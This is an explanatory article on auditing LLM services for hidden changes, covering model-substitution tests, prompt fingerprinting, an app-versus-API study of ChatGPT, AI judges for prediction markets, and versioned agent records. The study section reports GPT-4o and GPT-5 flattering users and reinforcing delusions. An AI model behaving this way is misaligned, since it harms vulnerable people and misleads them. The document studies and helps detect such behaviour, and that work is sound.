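Similarity is the average share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Suppose answers from the same set match at 40% of positions. If nothing has changed, answers from different sets should also match at about 40%, and the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If they match at only 35%, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1. The tester then shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

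In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and each test cost less than $1. Eleven services gave answers that were detectably different from those of the published weights. On one task, the answers from Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

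Whether a service passes can depend on the prompts. Fireworks' version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding and general instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on companies that resell access to models, warns that a pass doesn't certify a service as faithful. One reseller's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from the official version on maths and science questions.

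### Tracking token probabilities

Detecting a small change from a model's text alone takes many answers. If the chance that an answer starts with "approve" falls from 60% to 58%, a tester would need about 9,500 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which could make a shift of this size visible after a few requests.

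Chauvin and colleagues used this in a method they call logprob tracking. The tester sends the single letter "x" and requests one token. The API returns that token and a list of up to 20 likely alternatives with their log probabilities. These numbers vary slightly between requests because of rounding, so the tester averages them over repeated requests. The test statistic is:

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

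Suppose "refuse" is the only other possible first token in the example. The log probability of "approve" falls from −0.511 to −0.545 and that of "refuse" rises from −0.916 to −0.868, so S is about 0.041. The tester uses shuffling, as before, to check whether a value this large could be due to chance.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small models. They measured accuracy as the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logprob tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the text comparison by Gao and colleagues and 0.878 for a set of algebra questions. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two methods. Logprob tracking could detect a single step of further training, but it was poor at detecting changes made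 with LoRA, a kind of training that alters the weights much less.

They then monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months. At a 5% error rate, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms per service each year, so they set a much stricter threshold. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, so the figure of 37 is an estimate that outsiders can't check.

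Monitoring an API can also miss faults in a product built on it, as it would have with Claude Code in spring 2026.

### When providers hide the probabilities

Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the first token of each answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities. At temperature zero, rounding or a tiny change to the model can change which of the two is returned.

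To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those whose replies begin with different words. The tester then sends each of these prompts 50 times and records how often each first word appears. In later checks, the tester sends five of the prompts three times each and compares the word frequencies with the earlier ones. If a prompt used to produce two words equally often and now produces only one, the model has probably changed.

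One prompt alone would be unreliable, because an unchanged model with two equally likely words gives the same word three times in a row 25% of the time. This happens on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

On altered versions of nine models, the method scored 0.9 on the same accuracy scale, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that also used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers then checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Only one was confirmed, by Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company had started sending requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice its size. This is still better evidence than the 37 unconfirmed cases.

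The researchers found at least one border input on only 78% of the services they searched. A model's border inputs may disappear when the model changes, so the tester may have to search again. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* avoids repeated searches by using a fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model. Deterministic serving could also remove many border inputs, because the same prompt would then always give the same first word at temperature zero. The test would probably report this as a change, even though the weights were the same.

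| Method | What the tester needs | Works without the service's token probabilities? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | A reference copy or saved answers | Yes | Under $1 per test |
| Logprob tracking (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | Saved probabilities | No | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | Control of temperature and a visible first word | Yes | $2.20 a year, hourly |

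*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes another option. The test compares a service with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs, and needs token probabilities only from that copy. Its queries are hard to recognise as a test, so a dishonest provider would find it hard to answer them with the genuine model while giving everyone else a cheaper one.

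### Checking whether a known prompt is in use

A customer who has read a published prompt may want to know whether the company still uses it. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, where the owner of a prompt suspects that someone has copied it. The owner collects outputs from a model running the prompt, then tests whether the suspect service's outputs are more similar to these than to outputs from an unrelated baseline.

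The study used 288,000 responses from four model families. The choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in output. When the suspect service ran the same model, the test scored 0.876 on the accuracy scale above. It still worked when someone had paraphrased the prompt, but adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone could make it fail. On one short-answer task, accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing.

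A failed match is therefore weak evidence that a company has changed its policy, since the company may have changed only the agent's tone. Some changes would also survive a successful match, because most of the agent's replies would stay the same if, for example, the refund shop raised its $200 limit to $250. A consumer group that suspected a change to the 30-day rule would learn more by asking about purchases delivered 29 and 31 days ago.

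This kind of test also needs the full prompt. Anthropic's published prompts seem to leave out most of the text its chat apps use, so a researcher who ran one through the API should expect some differences even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

### The chatbot interface audit

Most people use chatbots through an app, where testers can't set the temperature or easily send thousands of requests. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using both the app and the API.

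Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. It started each conversation with one of 14 messages, such as one saying that everyday noises seemed to answer the user's thoughts. The researchers ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both the app and the API, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns. For the app, research assistants copied every message by hand, using new accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't affect the next.

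Two assistants graded each reply. They rated the strength of each instance of negative behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, from 1 to 3. They did the same for positive behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. The table shows the average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Negative behaviour | Positive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
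| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse in the API than in the app. The gap in negative behaviour is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker. Its gap in negative behaviour could easily be due to chance, and its larger gap in positive behaviour is only about 1.8 standard errors.

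OpenAI says the API name used for GPT-5, "gpt-5-chat-latest", points to the version currently used in ChatGPT. But even with the same underlying model, the app can have a different system prompt, tools or safety filters from the API. OpenAI had announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model. Many of the test conversations were sensitive, and this routing would make GPT-4o in the app look more like GPT-5, as it does in the table. Kirgis and colleagues could not check from outside whether this routing had happened.

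They also compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark that supplied the opening messages. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, GPT-5's replies had about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. By October, positive behaviour far outweighed negative.

GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates. A change in the simulated user or the grader would probably have moved them too, so the reversal most likely came from GPT-5 or the way OpenAI served it. OpenAI broke no promise, because "gpt-5-chat-latest" is a moving name and not a pinned version. But anyone who cited the August results in October would have described behaviour that API users no longer got. Results for a pinned version can stay useful until its retirement, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically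 for naught" if models can change this quickly.

This kind of audit takes a lot of manual work. User complaints are easier to gather but much less reliable. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the version available when each user wrote. They flagged versions whose average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. But 0.3 was also the average change between versions, so a flagged version was not necessarily unusual. Many complaints were about login problems and advertisements rather than the model. A company can also change the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app.

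### Finding out what changed

A test can show that a service behaves differently without showing why. The provider may have changed the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the settings or the serving software, or sent the request to another model. In an app, stored memory is another possible cause.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a prompt change can easily look like a model change. The study tested five small models with each of three added system messages, leaving the weights unchanged. The text comparison by Gao and colleagues found a difference in 10 of the 15 cases. For three models, adding a system message containing a single space was enough to produce a difference.

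*AgentProv* counts these results as false alarms, which is right if the tester wants to know whether the provider swapped the model. But the test was correct for a user who wants to know whether the service's behaviour changed. The same distinction applies to the 11 Llama services that failed in 2024, because some may have run the published weights with a hidden prompt.

*AgentProv* describes an alternative test based on which tools the model chooses. The tester offers several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one the model picks, since different models have different preferences. The tester repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations, then adds up the squared differences between each tool's old and new share of the picks. The test costs less than $1 and doesn't need the service to return any text. It distinguished all 630 pairs of different models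 and gave one false alarm in the 15 cases with an added system message.

That false alarm came with the longest message, which was only about 50 tokens. Real agents' system prompts can run to thousands of words, many of them about tools, and could easily change which tool a model prefers. The test may therefore flag a long new prompt as a new model. It could also miss a small edit that matters to customers, such as a new refund deadline.

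A simpler check for hidden text uses the input token count that many APIs report. If a tester's message should take 12 tokens and the API reports 37, the provider has probably added 25. Wang and colleagues scanned 75 services on OpenRouter and found that 44% deviated from the model's official format, in some cases because of a hidden system prompt. This check would miss a rewritten prompt with the same number of tokens.

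Testers can narrow down the cause further by running comparisons side by side.

| Comparison | Likely cause if only the first one changes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| An old account, and several new ones with memory off | Memory or personal settings | Whether the company is trying out different versions on different accounts |
| The app, and a pinned version in the API | The app's prompt, tools, filters, routing or choice of model | Which of these changed |
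| One provider's copy of an open-weight model, and the tester's own copy | Something at that provider | Whether it changed the weights, the prompt or the serving software |
| The service at busy hours, and at quiet hours | Routing or serving | Whether the provider intended it |

Suppose a researcher asks ChatGPT the same 40 questions every week, both in the app, using temporary chats on new accounts, and through the API, using a pinned model version. In June, the app's answers become shorter while the API's stay the same. Memory can't be the cause, because the temporary chats had none. The pinned model probably hasn't changed either, so the researcher can look for the cause in the app.

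If a company publishes its prompt and the archive shows an edit that week, the researcher can run the old and new prompts on the same API model. If only the new prompt produces shorter answers, the edit is enough to explain the change, though an unpublished edit may have contributed. This test works only if the researcher started both series before June.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to find. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and according to Chauvin and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks. Three test requests sent at the peak would have had only a 41% chance of including an affected one. A dishonest reseller could also avoid detection by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. When Wang and colleagues simulated a service that did this for half of its requests, their test accepted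 the service as genuine.

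## Locking, versioning and rolling back

Outside tests can show that an agent's behaviour changed, but rarely why. A company can help by leaving evidence outsiders can check later. It could fix the prompt in advance, record every version it uses, or control what enters the agent's memory. The most detailed proposal for fixing a prompt comes from prediction markets, where large sums can depend on a single judgement.

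### A judge fixed before the betting starts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When an outcome is disputed, Polymarket, one of the largest markets, puts it to a vote by holders of a digital token called UMA, who may have bet on the result themselves. In 2025, traders bet over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Several news outlets described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit, but the vote settled the market as "no".

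In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposed using AI models to judge the outcomes of prediction markets. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, he suggests that whoever creates a market should specify an exact model version, its prompt and the information sources it may use. The creator commits to this specification on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to rewrite, and traders can read it before they bet. After the event, the model runs with that prompt, and its answer determines who gets paid.

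Hall's main argument is that the model has no stake in the outcome and nobody can change the rules after people have bet. He accepts that the model will make mistakes but thinks it has to be predictable, because traders who know its tendencies can allow for them in the price.

This creates a problem that Hall complains about in existing markets, where prices reflect guesses about the settlement process as well as the event. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the judge wrongly answers "no" in a tenth of the cases where it does happen. A "yes" contract is then worth 63 cents instead of 70, so the price is a worse forecast of the event even though every trader understands the judge.

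A locked prompt also can't make a vague question precise. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) quotes a rule from Kalshi, another large exchange, under which a market would resolve to "yes" if a certain Claude model was the top-ranked AI model on 30 April 2026. The rule did not specify which ranking counted, and rankings can disagree. A model with this rule in its prompt would have to choose a ranking, as Kalshi's staff did.

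### What a hash proves

To show that a specification hasn't changed, its creator can publish a hash of it. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. The creator calculates:

C = H(model version, prompt, sources, settings, r)

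H is the hash function, r is a long random number, and C is the commitment, which the creator publishes when the market opens. Once the creator reveals the items in brackets, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with C. Without the random number, someone who knew most of a secret refund prompt could try every plausible refund limit until the hash matched.

Hall wants traders to see the whole specification from the start, so the commitment in his proposal only guards against later changes to that specification. A creator could instead keep the prompt secret until the market closes, but traders would then be betting on rules they hadn't read.

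A matching hash proves that the text is unchanged, but not that anyone ran the model on it. The operator could have used another prompt, or run the right one several times and published only the answer they liked. If the model answers "yes" 30% of the time, ten runs give a 97% chance of at least one "yes". The specification therefore has to fix the number of runs and how to combine their answers.

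The model version is also a weak point. The creator can hash the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with a copy can check that it matches. With a closed model, the creator can commit only to a name, which may not always refer to the same model.

### Reruns and attested hardware

A losing trader could check the operator by running the model again, but Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall, points out that the second run might give the opposite answer. With ordinary serving, such a mismatch wouldn't show that anyone had cheated.

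Deterministic serving would remove this excuse. According to Bankless, a company called EigenAI claims that its system produced identical output in all 10,000 test runs, using identical graphics chips and its own mathematical software. The operator publishes an encrypted result, which stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. If someone does, independent verifiers rerun the model, and the operator loses a deposit if the results differ.

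Attested hardware can help verify where an answer came from without a rerun. The chip runs a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter, then signs a statement identifying the program. If the statement also covers hashes of the weights, the prompt, the evidence and the answer, an outsider can confirm that this answer came from this model with this input, even if a second run would give a different answer.

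The outsider still has to trust the chip's maker. Unless the system counts the runs, an operator could run the model many times and publish only one signed result. If the judge is a closed model on a provider's server, a statement from the operator's machine covers only the software that sent the request.

Neither method tests whether the answer is right. If the model misreads a news report, a deterministic rerun will repeat the mistake.

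### How well models judge

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models with web search on 259 disputed Polymarket markets. Each model judged each market three times, and the paper compared the model's majority answer with the final settlement.

| Model | Agreed with the settlement | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
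| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o gave conflicting answers on more than a third of the markets, so losing traders would have had good reason to ask for a rerun. GPT-4o Search Preview was more consistent but agreed with the settlement less often.

Agreement with the settlement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because some votes may have been wrong. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote, but a model with web access might have found a later report of the result, which would make its score too high.

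Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Market creators therefore can't rely on a model to pick out the contracts that need a human judge.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same search results for each of 1,189 Kalshi questions with known outcomes. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence reached 83.4%. Voting helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. For example, all three answered "no" when asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season, because none of the ten search results mentioned that he had.

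When the models read each other's reasoning before a final vote, accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota blames confident models that talked others out of correct answers. But the models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers during this debate, for a net loss of two correct ones. Their answers must already have been worse than in the ordinary vote before the debate began, although the procedure up to that point was supposedly the same. Something else probably differed between the two tests. The paper also calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results, so anyone repeating the study would not know which to use.

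Agreement among the three models helped predict whether their answer was right. When all three agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right on 97.9% of 563 questions. When they split, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota suggests settling the confident, unanimous cases automatically and sending the rest, about half of the total, to people.

Accuracy also varies by subject. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test on 1,660 outcomes from markets with over $100,000 in trades each. According to Kota, the system was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones.

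Kalshi itself gives the model a smaller role. Two staff members independently decide an outcome, and an AI agent called Harrison compares their answers with its own, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*. If Harrison is wrong, staff have to review the case again, but nobody loses money automatically.

### Bad sources, retired models and wrong answers

A locked judge can still give the wrong result if its sources are late or have been altered. Hall describes a market on when a US government shutdown would end, which was settled using a federal agency's website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its site until the next day, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. In another market, on control of territory in Ukraine, someone allegedly edited the online map that determined the outcome. Requiring several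 independent sources would reduce both risks.

Web pages can also change between the original decision and a rerun, so the operator should save the pages the model read and publish their hash with the answer. Kota stored the search results for each question so that other researchers could rerun the models on the same evidence.

A public prompt also lets people with money at stake rehearse against the same model and learn what tends to persuade it. Keeping the prompt secret until the market closes would make this harder but would sacrifice the openness that Hall wants. Using varied sources and having people review suspicious cases would have smaller drawbacks.

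A prediction market can also still be open when the model judging it is retired. GPT-5.2's users had about three months' notice of its retirement, while a market on an election may stay open for a year or more. The contract therefore needs to either use an open-weight model as the judge or name a replacement.

Ordinary legal contracts, which can run for decades, would face the same problem. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) propose "Choice of Model" clauses to regulate how courts use language models to infer a contract's missing terms. When they hid terms from real contracts, models predicted them correctly 88% of the time and lawyers 59%, though the models were right only about 60% of the time where the parties had agreed something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman also cite Jonathan Choi, who argues that models' legal judgements are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.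 If a clause specified the model but not the prompt, the parties could therefore still dispute the result.

The strongest reason to allow review of a locked judge's answers is that some will be wrong. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025. Token holders settled it as "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, and the system offered no independent review. The paper proposes that anyone who believes a vote was wrong could pay a deposit to have it reviewed. Voters who backed a wrong outcome would lose money, which would go to the affected traders.

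A market that uses a model as judge could allow a similar appeal. This would bring back some human discretion, but the contract could state in advance who may overrule the model, on what grounds and by what date. Rulings would be a little less predictable, but that seems better than paying out millions on an obvious mistake.

### One record for each decision

The refund shop can't keep its agent locked for years, because laws and products change. Instead, it can allow changes and save a complete record of what produced each decision.

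| Part | What the shop saves |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version |
| Prompt | The full text, including anything the software added |
| Tools | Their descriptions and permissions, and the results they returned |
| Memory | The notes the agent received, and the state of the whole store |
| Settings | Temperature, seed and limit on passes |
| Release | Version number, author, reason for the change and test results |

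Guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, titled *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs*, assigns every prompt one of four stages: draft, review, active or archived. Each prompt has an owner, a stated purpose and test criteria. The release software blocks a prompt from becoming active until it has passed its tests and someone has approved it. Archived prompts remain available for audits. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends giving all the files in a release a shared label, which the shop could attach to every decision.

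AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* lists system prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries among the things to version, but not the model version or memory. This is a serious gap. In an example from AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management*, a new model interprets "escalate" differently, and support tickets go missing until users complain. If this happened to refund claims over $200, a record of the prompt alone would show no change.

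AWS suggests testing the new version in shadow mode, where it processes real cases but its decisions don't take effect. Staff can then compare those decisions with the ones the shop actually made.

### Staged release and rollback

After these tests, AWS recommends sending 5% to 10% of cases to the new version and expanding only if the results are good. For the refund shop, this would quickly catch large faults but not small ones. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 letters a day and sends 5% of them to the new version. If the share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 60%, the shop has an 80% chance of detecting the fall after about 50 letters, or one day. For a fall to 77%, the same chance of detection takes about 1,600 letters, or about a month. Small changes are therefore easier to find in a replay test before release.

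If something goes wrong, AWS wants the team to restore a version that the team has explicitly marked as good. The most recent version may have gone live only an hour earlier, so it isn't always safe. Rollback should take less than five minutes, and the team should rehearse it every quarter. AWS's *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* ranks teams on five levels of maturity. Teams at the second level can roll back manually, but only those at the third level and above have tested their rollback instructions.

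Restoring an earlier version doesn't correct the decisions already made. In the month it takes to notice the 3-point fall, the faulty version would make about 50 extra mistakes. The shop can find and recheck that version's decisions only if each record shows which version was used. A date alone isn't enough, because during a staged release identical claims from two customers can be handled by different versions on the same day.

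These records help outsiders only if the shop can't quietly rewrite them. The shop could give each customer a hash of her record and publish a daily hash that covers all the records and the previous day's hash. If it later changed an old record, the hashes would no longer match. They still wouldn't show that the record was accurate when the shop created it.

### Checks on what an agent remembers

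An agent's memory can change with every case, so the shop can't review it like a new prompt. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes SSGM, a framework that puts software between the agent and its memory. The software checks each note the agent tries to save against a protected set of core facts and rejects the note if it contradicts them. If the refund policy is one of those facts, the software should block the note "customers may return working items after 40 days". But the note "customers prefer quick checks" would pass because it doesn't contradict the policy, even though it could lead the agent to miss a fault report.

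A second filter controls which notes the agent receives. It checks whether the current user may see a note and whether the note is recent enough, using the formula:

w = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last used the note, while η and κ control how quickly the note loses weight. The software leaves out notes whose weight w falls below a threshold. Suppose the agent hasn't used the customer's day-12 fault report by day 34, so t is 22 days. With η at 30 days, the report's weight is 0.48 if κ is 1 and 0.58 if κ is 2. If the threshold is 0.5, the software leaves the report out in the first case and includes it in the second, which could decide whether the customer gets her refund.

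SSGM also keeps a ledger, a permanent record of the original observations that the software can add to but not edit. From time to time, it compares the agent's working notes with the ledger and corrects them. The framework measures how far the notes have departed from the truth as:

drift = 1 − similarity(E(notes), E(truth))

E is a text's embedding, and the ledger is used as a proxy for the truth. Drift is one minus the similarity, so a similarity of 0.92 gives a drift of 0.08. Like other embedding distances, this one can miss small differences that matter. For example, "Fault reported on day 12" and "fault reported on day 32" would probably score as almost identical, although only one of them might support a refund.

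The paper argues that regular corrections keep drift within limits. If each update adds at most 0.002, drift could reach 1.0 after 500 updates without corrections. With a correction every 20 updates, it can reach at most 0.04 plus whatever error the last correction left behind. But the proof assumes that every correction leaves only a small error, which is the hardest part to achieve.

Nobody has shown that SSGM works in practice. The paper reports no experiments and leaves three predictions for others to test, including that the checks will limit drift and that they will slow the agent down. It also warns that strict checks could block legitimate updates, such as a customer's new address.

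### Snapshots and deletion requests

The shop needs a snapshot of the agent's memory for each version it may want to restore. Otherwise, notes saved under a bad prompt would remain after a rollback. In Tallam's rollback experiment, the agent's memory still affected its answers after its old instructions returned.

Restoring an old snapshot removes these notes but also deletes useful ones, such as fault reports that arrived during the month. If the shop keeps a ledger of original observations, it can restore the snapshot and then add back the customers' reports without the agent's conclusions about them.

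But the more the shop keeps, the harder it is to delete a customer's data. Data protection laws such as the EU's give people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. If a customer asks the shop to forget her and it only removes her notes from the agent's current memory, her data will still be in the snapshots and the ledger, and the next rollback could restore it.

The shop could encrypt each customer's entries, including those in its snapshots, with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asks for deletion. The hashes would still show that nobody had changed the remaining entries. Summaries are harder to clean because the agent may have merged the customer's remarks with other people's. The shop would have to record which entries each summary came from and rewrite the affected summaries without the customer's entries.

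Deletion also makes the customer's own case impossible to replay, so the shop should warn her if she has an appeal open. If her fault report had supported other customers' refunds, their records would become incomplete too. The shop could keep the fact that one buyer reported crackling headphones, as long as nobody could link it to her.

### The headphones appeal

Suppose the agent refuses the customer with the crackling headphones because the filter dropped her day-12 report as too old. The arrangement determines what she can show on appeal.

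| Arrangement | What she could establish | What she would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Locked prompt with a published hash | The refund policy is the same as when she bought the headphones | That the agent received this text |
| Locked prompt with attested hardware | The refusal came from this model, prompt and input | That the input included everything relevant |
| Versioned records | Which model, prompt, tool results and notes led to the refusal, if the shop shows her | That the shop recorded them accurately |
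| Governed memory | Her report reached the shop on day 12, and the filter removed it | That the ledger is complete |

The locked prompt would be of little use to her beyond confirming that the shop hadn't changed its policy. If staff reran the case faithfully without the day-12 report, the agent would refuse her again. The versioned record would list the notes the agent received, so she could point out that her report was missing. With the ledger as well, staff could find the report, see why the filter dropped it, and rerun the case several times with the report restored. If the agent then nearly always approved the refund, the missing report would explain the refusal.

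The customer may not need versioned records or a ledger if she has kept the message she sent on day 12. But the shop could use them to find other customers whose fault reports the filter had dropped, including those who never appealed.
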